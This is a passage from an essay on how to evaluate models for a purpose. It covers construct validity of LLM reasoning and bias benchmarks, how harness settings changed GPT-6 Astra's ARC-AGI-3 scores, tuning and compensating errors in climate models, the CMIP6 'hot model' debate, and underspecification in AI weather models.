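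Suppose a language model correctly adds a thousand pairs of numbers of up to four digits. "It can add" and "it can add numbers of up to four digits" both fit the results, and both would still fit if the model solved another thousand problems of the same kind. Nobody expects the artificial word "grue" to describe real emeralds, but the narrower description of the model could easily be true. An evaluator can separate these two descriptions by trying longer numbers, but she can't test every other possible description, such as "it can add when the question is in English". Goodman's answer was to prefer terms with a longer record of use in past predictions. "Reasoning" has a long record of such use for people, but only a short one for language models.

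Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a claim about a capability needs a network of tested relations. The idea comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 about constructs, which are attributes such as reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to particular tasks and to other constructs.

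A researcher who follows this approach writes down the network before building any benchmark. She might borrow a well-supported theory of human abilities in which reasoning includes continuing sequences, making deductions and planning. She would expect reasoning to correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. She then builds a benchmark for each task and checks that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. She combines the task scores into a reasoning score, tests many models, and checks whether the correlations match her predictions.

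This makes the rival descriptions harder to defend. A model that has memorised many sequence puzzles will do well at sequences but probably not at planning, so its scores won't fit the expected pattern. When that happens, the researcher still has to decide whether the benchmarks are bad or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, though he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need revising for language models.

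Freiesleben defends the network against two other accounts of what makes a test of a construct valid. One, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too much to ask of language models, because research on their inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition. Borsboom objects that correlations, however strong, are not enough. Freiesleben agrees that they don't prove a cause, but replies that a cause should produce correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary test.

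He objects that the other account, Kane's, helps people judge inferences about reasoning but doesn't help them say what reasoning is. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Kane also thought that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network of this sort, and Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory of the construct before anyone infers a capability from a score.

Kane's approach is the better starting point for someone deciding whether to use a model. The charity can ask whether tenants end up taking the right step, and it can make its argument without settling whether the model can reason. The network matters when someone cites a capability as a reason to expect success in an untested use. If the developer says the model will cope with unusual eviction notices because it is good at legal reasoning, the charity should ask what else a model with that ability should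 be able to do, and whether this one can do it.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers and found that 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They regard GSM8K as generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics problems, but are more doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning, partly because the problems also test reading comprehension.

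### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

If benchmarks measured the constructs in their names, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, with 17 covering four capabilities and 39 covering seven aspects of safety. Before comparing the rankings, they dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and another four because the results depended too much on how models formatted their answers.

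The capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, but rankings from benchmarks with different labels matched about as well as rankings from benchmarks with the same label. Rankings for reasoning and for knowledge were hard to tell apart. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in individual questions. They could predict which questions a model would get right about as well with a single ability level for both kinds of benchmark as with a separate level for each.

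Many of the safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same label, and sometimes ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. A good result on one bias benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a good result even on another bias benchmark.

Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of sharing a label and sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, sharing a label no longer predicted agreement.

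They also examined BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also be bad at noticing missing information. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. This is a real case of Goodman's problem, because the hypotheses "unbiased" and "good at reading carefully" predict many of the same right answers.

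The study does not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because bias may be several different things that have no reason to go together. On the capability side, Desai and colleagues did not separate out general ability, which could explain why models that are good at one thing are good at most things, even if reasoning and knowledge are distinct. Still, anyone who argues from a high reasoning score that a model will succeed at a new job should be able to say what that score adds to the fact that the model is strong in general, and on this evidence it may not add much.

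### When every score is low

A low score needs interpreting too. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition run by sociologists, researchers used data from a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for whether a household was in material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job.

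Freiesleben and Zezulka think the scores support the conclusion that predictions of life outcomes from the kind of data usually available will be poor. They argue that concluding life outcomes are inherently unpredictable takes two further assumptions. The first is that the models were varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to what anyone could achieve. This is doubtful because the survey had nearly 13,000 variables, about three for every family. The second is that the survey recorded the things that matter. Later interviews with 40 of the teenagers and their families cast doubt on this. One child had done better at school than the models predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about.

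### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A low score can also come from the test equipment. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8 per cent partly to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and decides what the model can see of its earlier work. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the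 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. But in September, ARC Prize itself tested the newer GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize published both figures on the same day. They also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, so the fairest comparison is along the rows:

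| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored about 36 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness than on the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better on the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than on the Standard one with maximum effort.

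The Standard score measures how well Astra plays when all it can carry forward is a limited record of the game and whatever it writes in its visible notes. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions, and it uses the same simple interface for every company's models so that it can compare them. That is a reasonable aim, but the same interface may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so their scores may drop more than other models' scores when a harness removes that reasoning.

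The other figure, 99.9 per cent, measures Astra together with the memory system that OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI used this figure at Astra's launch to claim that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. It is the more relevant figure for a customer who would run Astra with the same settings, because the harness is part of how that customer would use the model (Parker's W). But it is not comparable with a score from the other harness. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

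Neither figure is much help to the company with the payroll software. ARC Prize says its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. The company would learn more by choosing the harness it plans to use and testing the model in that harness on some of the company's own past repairs.

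## Climate models: judging a use that cannot be tested directly

A climate scientist who wants to know how warm the world will be in 2080 has no past cases to test a model on, unlike the company with the payroll software, which can use its own past repairs. Nobody has measured a climate with as much carbon dioxide as the air may hold by then, and she has to give an answer for several emission scenarios, most of which will never happen. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the next day's weather, year after year. Knutti (2017) contrasts this with climate projections, where confidence has to come largely from understanding how the climate works.

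The available tests are all indirect. In the best known, researchers start a model in 1850, give it the changes in greenhouse gases and other influences since then, and check whether it reproduces the warming that thermometers recorded. A bad failure is good reason to doubt the model, but it is much less clear how much confidence a pass justifies.

### Two models with the same past

A constructed example shows the difficulty. Climate scientists call an outside push on the planet's energy balance a forcing, and they measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing because they trap heat. Aerosols, the fine particles that come from burning coal and other fuels, have a negative one overall, because they reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. In the simplest possible climate model,

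warming = sensitivity × (greenhouse forcing + aerosol forcing),

where sensitivity is the warming in °C for each W/m². Here are two such models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Past net forcing | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Past warming | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Future net forcing | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Future warming | 2.25 °C | 4.5 °C |

Both models match a past warming of 1.0 °C exactly. Model B responds twice as strongly, but its stronger aerosol cooling cancels the difference. In the future scenario, greenhouse gases keep rising while clean-air rules remove most of the aerosols. Little aerosol cooling remains to offset model B's stronger response, so it warms twice as much as model A.

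At least one of the models must have compensating errors, like the wind and pressure errors in the storm surge example, but the past warming cannot show which one. It rules out some combinations, such as a sensitivity of 1.0 with an aerosol forcing of −1, which would have produced 2.0 °C. However, it determines only the product of sensitivity and net forcing, and the projection depends on the sensitivity alone.

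Checking temperatures partway through the same record can help. Suppose that by 1975 the greenhouse forcing had reached only 1.5 W/m², while the aerosols were already at full strength. Model A would then give 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25 °C of warming by 1975, and model B would give 1.0 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.5 °C of cooling. Although the models agree on the total warming, someone who knew the temperature in 1975 could tell them apart.

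The equation leaves out a great deal. It treats the world as a single average temperature, assumes that the sensitivity never changes, and ignores the climate's natural ups and downs. Its most important omission is the ocean, which absorbs heat and delays the warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, use a fuller approximation, which one can write as

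warming ≈ *F* / (*L* + *εγ*).

*F* is the forcing and *L* is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, so a more sensitive model has a smaller *L*. The term *εγ* stands for the heat that goes into the deep ocean, adjusted for where the warming happens. Their own model has *L* = 1.65, *ε* = 1.2 and *γ* = 0.8, which gives about 0.38 °C of warming per W/m². They lower *L* to 0.85 for a much more sensitive version, which gives about 0.55 °C.

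The second version therefore warms about 44 per cent more in the short run, even though doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm it by about 7 °C instead of about 3 °C. The simple equation exaggerates how much two such models would differ within a few decades. But the ocean also makes the evaluator's problem worse, because it keeps much of the difference in sensitivity from showing up during the period for which she has thermometer readings.

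### The same trade-off in real models

Real climate models contain thousands of interacting processes. Their sensitivity results from how they represent clouds, ice, water vapour and other processes, and modellers do not set it directly. Even so, Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found the same pattern as in models A and B across a wide range of models. The total forcing from human activity differed between models by a factor of two, and the models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Much of the spread came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

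Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a similar but fairly weak relation in the next generation of models, with a correlation of about −0.5. He thought it was unlikely to be chance. Modellers know the observed warming, and this plausibly influenced which forcing data they used and which uncertain processes they included. Only 7 of the 23 models included the effect of aerosols on cloud brightness. If that effect is large, the models matched past warming partly because most of them left it out. Knutti thought the total aerosol effect was probably smaller than most aerosol models suggested.

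He also tested how much the trade-off matters by running a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol strengths. When he selected runs in which the two were correlated as they are in the big models, the spread in simulated twentieth-century warming shrank by about 20 per cent. A much stronger correlation, of −0.8, cut it by more than half. By 2100 the effect was small in both cases, because greenhouse gases then far outweigh aerosols. So the trade-off makes the models' simulations of past warming more alike than their workings justify, but it barely narrows the range of their long-term projections.

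None of this undermines the finding that people caused most of the recent warming. As Knutti points out, that finding is based on the pattern of warming across places and times, and studies can establish it even after removing the global average.

The problem has not gone away in recent models. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, list how much each of several dozen models warmed between 1975 and 2019. They also list each model's transient climate response, which is its warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year. Three of the models warmed by almost the same amount:

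| Model | Warming 1975–2019 | Transient climate response |
|---|---|---|
| NorESM2-LM | 0.82 °C | 1.48 °C |
| CESM2 | 0.82 °C | 2.06 °C |
| EC-Earth3-Veg | 0.81 °C | 2.62 °C |

The list gives one simulation per model, so chance variation in the simulated weather may explain part of the match. But the middle column alone gives no reason to prefer one of these models to another, even though the last responds to carbon dioxide nearly 80 per cent more strongly than the first.

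### Tuning a model to the record

Every climate model contains numbers that its developers cannot measure directly or work out from physics, such as how quickly a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Developers tune these numbers, adjusting them until the model behaves reasonably. Most tune the planet's energy balance, because otherwise the simulated climate would drift from the real one. In a survey of 23 modelling centres that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35 per cent called twentieth-century warming an important target in developing their models, and 30 per cent did not consider it at all.

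Mauritsen and Roeckner are unusually frank about how this works. In 2013, their group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg corrected some programming errors in its atmosphere model. The group then found that the model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans have adjusted, had risen from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. Even the old version had warmed more than observations showed. The group did not want to bring the errors back, and it had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the extra warming, so it decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C.

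Measuring the sensitivity properly takes weeks or months of computing. The group found a shortcut that ran overnight. It ran the atmosphere alone for ten years, ran it again with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, and worked out *L*, the extra energy lost to space for each degree. It then scaled from the old model:

new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old *L* / new *L*).

The corrected version had about half the old *L*, which doubled its warming from 3.5 to 7 °C. The developers could now try a change and see its effect on future warming the next morning. They reduced the warming to about 2.8 °C, and the average of 100 simulations with the finished atmosphere model follows the observed warming very closely.

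That close match should not be counted as a successful prediction. Suppose an evaluator expects a model that is adequate for projections to match the past 90 per cent of the time, and an inadequate one to match it 30 per cent of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If developers adjust every model until it matches, both figures approach 100 per cent, and a match leaves the odds almost unchanged.

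The temperature record was still useful for the Hamburg model, because it gave the group a reason to reject the 7 °C version. Knutti recommends treating past warming this way, as a constraint on which models are acceptable rather than as an independent test of finished models. This seems right, and it means that an evaluator can use the record either to shape the model or to test it. If she uses it to shape the model, she can't also cite the fit as new support.

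Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match with past warming a necessary but insufficient test for projections. They also used a two-layer climate model to test the alternative they had not taken, which combined a sensitivity of 7 °C with aerosol cooling raised from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m². This version reached about the right total warming but was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Real aerosol forcing grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, so it cannot cancel decades of rising greenhouse forcing year by year. The two versions hardly differed on another check, the rate at which the planet was gaining heat in 2011 (0.76 and 0.80 W/m²).

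Since developers tune some outputs and not others, the untuned ones make better tests. *Differentiable Programming for Earth System Modeling* (2022) explains that tuning usually targets large-scale features, such as the global energy balance, global temperature and sea ice, and constrains regional features less. It also describes a continuing debate about how much of the models' simulated twentieth-century warming results from tuning.

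### What scientists add to fit

Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, note that people usually judge a climate model by how well its results agree with observations and with other models. They want scientists to explain how each kind of agreement bears on the model's adequacy for projections, and to consider background knowledge as well, above all the physics.

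Physical understanding matters because a formula that merely fits today's climate may fail in a warmer one, whereas the conservation of energy will still hold. The tuning of the Hamburg model provides two examples. The strongest control on the model's climate sensitivity was the mixing of shallow tropical clouds with the surrounding air, and Mauritsen and Roeckner can explain why. When mixing is weak, the model's low clouds sit almost entirely in the lowest kilometre. In a warmer climate that layer dries out, the clouds vanish, and more sunlight reaches the sea. Stronger mixing spreads the clouds higher, where the air gets moister as the climate warms, so cloud losses and gains roughly balance. Another setting, the humidity at which clouds form, was almost the only one that could correct rainfall over tropical land, but they say it is unclear to them how it does so. An evaluator therefore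 has more reason to expect the mixing adjustment to still work in 2080.

Agreement among climate models is hard to interpret because modelling groups borrow each other's code, use the same theories and train the same people. If thirty groups had worked independently and all found a climate sensitivity of about 3 °C, they would be unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But two versions of the Hamburg model, for example, share one atmosphere model and have the same sensitivity, so it would be wrong to count them as two independent estimates.

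Statistics gives an idea of how much this costs. If *n* models have errors of the same typical size *σ*, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, then the variance of their average error is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

The variance of the average error is *σ*²/30 for thirty independent models. If their errors instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.52*σ*², slightly worse than for two independent models. Adding another hundred models of the same family would barely reduce it.

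Groups may also discard models whose results look wrong. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that earlier generations contain fewer models with high climate sensitivity than one would expect if development were random. They can only speculate about the reason, but their own experience shows that developers sometimes get rid of such a model before anyone else sees it. If this is common, part of the agreement between models reflects what the modellers already expected.

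The remaining addition is to test quantities relevant to the projection. Relevance is not obvious from a quantity's name. Knutti has pointed out that, across models, accuracy on present-day temperatures has little to do with projections of future ones. Recent warming is more useful. Models that have warmed more since the 1970s generally have a higher transient climate response, so scientists can use the observed warming to work out which responses are likely, a method called an emergent constraint. Boardman and colleagues did this with temperatures up to 2024 and estimated a transient climate response of 1.81 °C, with a 90 per cent range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. The range is wide partly because some models, such as the three in the table above, do not fit the pattern. The method also takes the relation between past and future from the models themselves, so an error they all share could distort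 the estimate.

Parker observes that Baumberger and colleagues say little about how to weigh these considerations against each other. They describe the result as an argument that supports its conclusion without proving it.

### The extrapolator's circle

All this evidence raises a more basic worry. To argue from the tested cases to the target, the evaluator has to show that they are alike in the ways that matter. But to show that, she seems to need knowledge of the target that would make the tested cases unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

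Steel was thinking mainly of biology and social science, and one of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Scientists can't feed people aflatoxin to see whether it causes liver cancer, and without doing so it seems they can't know whether people respond more like rats or more like mice.

His solution is to compare the mechanism rather than the final result. Researchers first work out in animals how the poison leads to cancer, stage by stage, including how the liver converts it into a form that damages DNA and then disposes of that form. They then study the same process in humans, for instance in liver cells or in blood samples from people who have eaten contaminated food, but they need to check only the stages where the species are likely to differ. They can often skip the early stages too, because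 an early difference that affects the outcome should show up at a later stage, as long as every path to the outcome runs through that stage. In this case the human evidence suggested that the rat was the better guide. The researchers used some knowledge of humans, but much less than they would have needed to answer the question directly.

Climate scientists can test part of a model's mechanism without waiting until 2080 to see whether its warming projection was right. Models disagree about future warming largely because of clouds, so scientists don't have to check every process with equal care. In the Hamburg model, the problem came from low tropical clouds that sat too close to the sea. Observers can already measure how high those clouds form and whether fewer of them form in warmer years.

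However, a climate scientist cannot sample the target, the climate of 2080, as Steel's biologist can sample human livers. The scientist has to assume that clouds in 2080 will follow the same mechanism as clouds today, and that no process that is unimportant now will become important by then. Physics supports this assumption, and so do tests on very different past climates such as the last ice age, but those tests are also indirect and have their own gaps. For climate models, Steel's method reduces the circularity but does not quite remove it. The method works best for modest changes over the next few decades and worst for extreme warming, where reassurance would be most valuable.

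### The "hot models"

Around 2019, climate scientists had to make this kind of judgement in public. Modelling centres had begun to release results for CMIP6, the sixth phase of an international project that compares models run on the same scenarios. In earlier phases, most models had an equilibrium climate sensitivity between 2 and 4.5 °C. According to ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem*, 10 of the 55 new models were above 5 °C.

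The hot models were good by the usual standards. Wendy Parker writes in *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) that they had excellent pedigrees, represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did more than acceptably well on a range of measures. Their developers thought them at least as good as their predecessors. Under "model democracy", the custom of counting each model's projection equally, the hot models would have pulled the average up.

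Other evidence pointed the other way. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, who wrote a *Nature* comment on the problem, summarise it in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). Many of the hot models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble reproducing that too. A large review had combined historical temperatures, evidence from the distant past and studies of physical processes, and had concluded that the range of likely sensitivities should be narrower. Several of the hot models also simulated temperatures that were too low in the later twentieth century, the same fault that Mauritsen and Roeckner had found in their two-layer experiment.

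In its sixth report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, stopped giving every model equal weight when projecting global temperature. It judged that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C and very likely between 2 and 5 °C. Its projections combined studies that weighted models by their agreement with past warming with results from a simple model set to the new sensitivity range. This put warming by 2100 at 0.2 to 0.7 °C below the unweighted average of the models, depending on the scenario.

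Hausfather and colleagues still recommend using the hot models for some questions. For estimating the most likely climate at a certain date, they suggest using only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, which excludes about 40 per cent of them. For studying a world 2 °C warmer, they suggest using every model and taking each one's results from the years when it reaches 2 °C. A hot model gets there too early, but the date makes little difference for most effects, though some depend on how fast the warming came or where the aerosols were. The hot models are the most useful ones for studying unlikely disasters. Some questions, such as the future risk of drought in the American Southwest, have little to do with sensitivity.

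Parker presents this as a case of judging adequacy for a purpose, and it is hard to describe otherwise. If researchers had given each model a single grade, they would have had to either let the hot models distort the warming estimates or discard their results on rain and drought. But keeping a model for a second purpose also requires evidence. A model may warm too much because of how it represents clouds, and clouds also affect rain, so a researcher who uses a hot model to study rainfall at 2 °C of warming should check that the same fault doesn't distort the rainfall results.

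Three months after the *Nature* comment, the journal published a letter that disagreed, *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022). A newer result gives critics of the screening some support. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports that a team led by Gyuleva tried to remove natural variability from the temperature record and found that it had held warming down between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier studies had used to grade the models. If this is right, some models were graded down for failing to reproduce a slowdown in warming that was due to chance.

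Boardman and colleagues' estimate is a useful check because their data run ten years past the end of that cool period and include the record heat of 2023 and 2024. The extra years raised their estimate only a little, and the hottest models, with transient responses of about 2.5 to 2.8 °C, are still outside their 90 per cent range. Giving those models less weight when projecting future warming still looks justified, but the exact cut-off looks less well supported than in 2022, especially for models just above 2.2 °C.

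There is no single rule for other users. *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles*, by Boyles, Nikiel and colleagues, sets out several options for the US Geological Survey. The choice is awkward for people who have few models to start with. In *Too Hot To Be True*, Lange (2022) told a workshop of climate-impact scientists that two of the five climate models in their comparison project were hot; dropping both would leave them with three.

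If modelling centres respond by tuning their new models to fall within the accepted range, the models might well improve, but in the next IPCC assessment their agreement with the range would no longer be evidence that the range is right. Similarly, the Hamburg model's fit with past warming is not evidence of its skill at prediction, because the model was tuned to match that warming.

### Possibilities instead of predictions

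Because of these troubles, Katzav proposes that scientists use climate models to find real possibilities instead of making precise predictions. In Parker's account of Katzav's 2014 argument, a real possibility is, very roughly, an outcome we have no good reason to think impossible. Katzav means this approach to replace assessing models for adequacy.

Parker again counts it as just an easier purpose. That is surely correct about her view, but he may still be right that the models can serve only that easier purpose.

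The easier purpose still needs evidence. Model B's 4.5 °C is a real possibility only if there is no good reason to rule out what produced it. If the temperatures of 1975 contradict its strong aerosol cooling, model B is no longer a reason to take 4.5 °C seriously, though a different model might be. Models also cannot show that something is impossible by failing to produce it, because limitations they share can hide a possibility, just as they can produce a false agreement. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports that some critics doubt any weighting by past performance, because all models differ from the real climate in fundamental ways and have limitations in common.

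Some decisions also require at least rough odds, not just a list of possibilities. Suppose a coastal city is choosing between two heights for a sea wall. If it knows only that 2.25 °C and 4.5 °C are both possible, it can check whether each wall would hold, but it can't work out whether the higher one is worth the money.

The IPCC gives odds in its "likely" and "very likely" ranges. Katzav's doubts apply less strongly to these ranges than to the output of any one model, because the ranges also draw on thermometer records, evidence of past climates and physics. The doubts still apply in part, since scientists use models to interpret much of that evidence. But the city could reasonably take its odds from the assessed range, and then use a hot model to see what would happen to the lower wall if warming turned out higher than expected.

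## How far the climate comparison applies to learned models

AI weather models are a good test of whether the lessons of climate modelling apply to models that learn from data. They describe the same atmosphere as the physical models, and the best of them are excellent at the task their developers trained them for. Scientists have also tried them on tasks much closer to climate projection, with mixed results.

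### What an AI weather model learns to do

Most of these models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. The usual one is ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by correcting a physical weather model with observations. During training, the AI model takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the errors smaller. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step as

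x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …).

Here x(t) is the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure across the grid at time t, and f is the network's estimate of how they will change. The hat marks a prediction. The time step Δt is often 6 or 12 hours. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps repeats the calculation 40 times, and each step after the first starts from the previous prediction.

Developers score AI weather forecasts by their average error over the next few days, usually against reanalysis data from years they kept out of training. By that measure, the best AI models now match or beat the leading physical ones. Training doesn't require a model to contain any law of physics, though some physics enters indirectly because a physical model helped produce the reanalysis data.

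Beucler and colleagues explain why projecting climate is a different aim from forecasting weather further ahead. A climate projection estimates how the statistics of the weather would change under different levels of greenhouse gases or aerosols, or different land use, not the weather on a particular day. They set two minimum requirements for an AI climate model. It must represent influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough that a scientist can change one without changing the others, and its developers must test it outside the conditions it learned from.

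### Eight AI models and a warmer sea

The first phase of the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) compared eight models from six groups. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the groups were to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model then received the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2024 and simulated the atmosphere above them five times, with the years from 2015 held out as a test. One model, DLESyM, had already trained on data up to the middle of 2016.

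The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. It rises steadily, so a model can use it to tell the date and memorise when events such as the big El Niños (temporary warmings of the tropical Pacific) happened. The rule prevented that shortcut, but it also meant nobody could change the greenhouse gases in these models separately from the sea.

Most of the AI models matched ERA5's average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, the physical model that Henn and colleagues used for comparison. This comparison somewhat favors the AI models, since they had learned from ERA5 and nobody had tuned the physical model to it. The AI models also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well, but most of them underestimated the trends in temperature and related quantities to some degree, even in the years they had trained on. In the test decade, when warming was faster, some followed it fairly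 closely, while ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 fell further behind.

For the hardest test, the groups ran their models again with every sea surface 2 °C warmer, and then 4 °C warmer. No observations exist of such conditions, but physical models and theory agree that the land should warm more than the sea. DLESyM and NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional physical core with learned parts, roughly reproduced this pattern. Two other models warmed, but no more over land than over sea. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 predicted that much of the land would get colder.

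The ordinary scores were only a limited guide to how the models would do on these tests. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) lists each model's average temperature bias in the training years. ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle were both 0.09 °C too warm, and DLESyM was 0.19 °C too cold. Someone choosing among those three by bias would have rejected DLESyM, the only one that handled the warmer sea plausibly. The score still had some value, since NeuralGCM had the smallest bias of all, at 0.07 °C, and did well on both tests.

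Henn and colleagues warn that a model's bad response to a much warmer sea may be weak evidence about its usefulness in a climate close to today's. The bad responses may also be partly due to how the models handle land, where there is no sea temperature to enter. DLESyM fills the gap with values interpolated from the sea, so the experiment warmed its inputs over land too, which may have helped it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM responded very differently even though both fill the gap with other land values.

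### Equal scores, different answers

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently under other conditions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the problem in a 2020 preprint, for which they trained copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For example, copies that read eye scans about equally well on the usual test differed more on scans from a camera type absent from the training data.

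A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a model estimates the warming over land from the warming of the sea, s, and some other sign of a changing climate, c:

land warming = a × s + b × c.

If s and c have always risen together by the same amount, the past data determine only the sum a + b. Say it is 1.5. These three models then fit every past year equally well, including any years their developers held out:

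| | a | b | Land warming if only the sea warms by 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 °C |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 °C |
| Model 3 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 °C |

Model 3 even cools the land. Nobody has shown that three of the AIMIP models failed this way, but the example shows that a good record does not rule out such a failure.

This is the same problem as in the two climate models with compensating errors, where past warming fixed only the product of sensitivity and forcing. An evaluator of a climate model can look for separate measurements of aerosol forcing, because it is a physical quantity. That is harder in a neural network, where whatever corresponds to a and b is spread over millions of unlabelled parameters. But she can often retrain a network from new random numbers and see how far the copies disagree, whereas building another climate model takes years.

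AIMIP shows the pattern of underspecification, though it is not a pure case, because its models differ in design as well as in their random numbers. Landsberg and colleagues found that the variance among five of the models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 K² in the training years and 0.69 K² in the test decade, but 1.42 K² with the sea 2 °C warmer. The last figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.78 to 1.70 K² that depends partly on which models they included. Even so, testing on ten years of new data had not revealed the extra disagreement.

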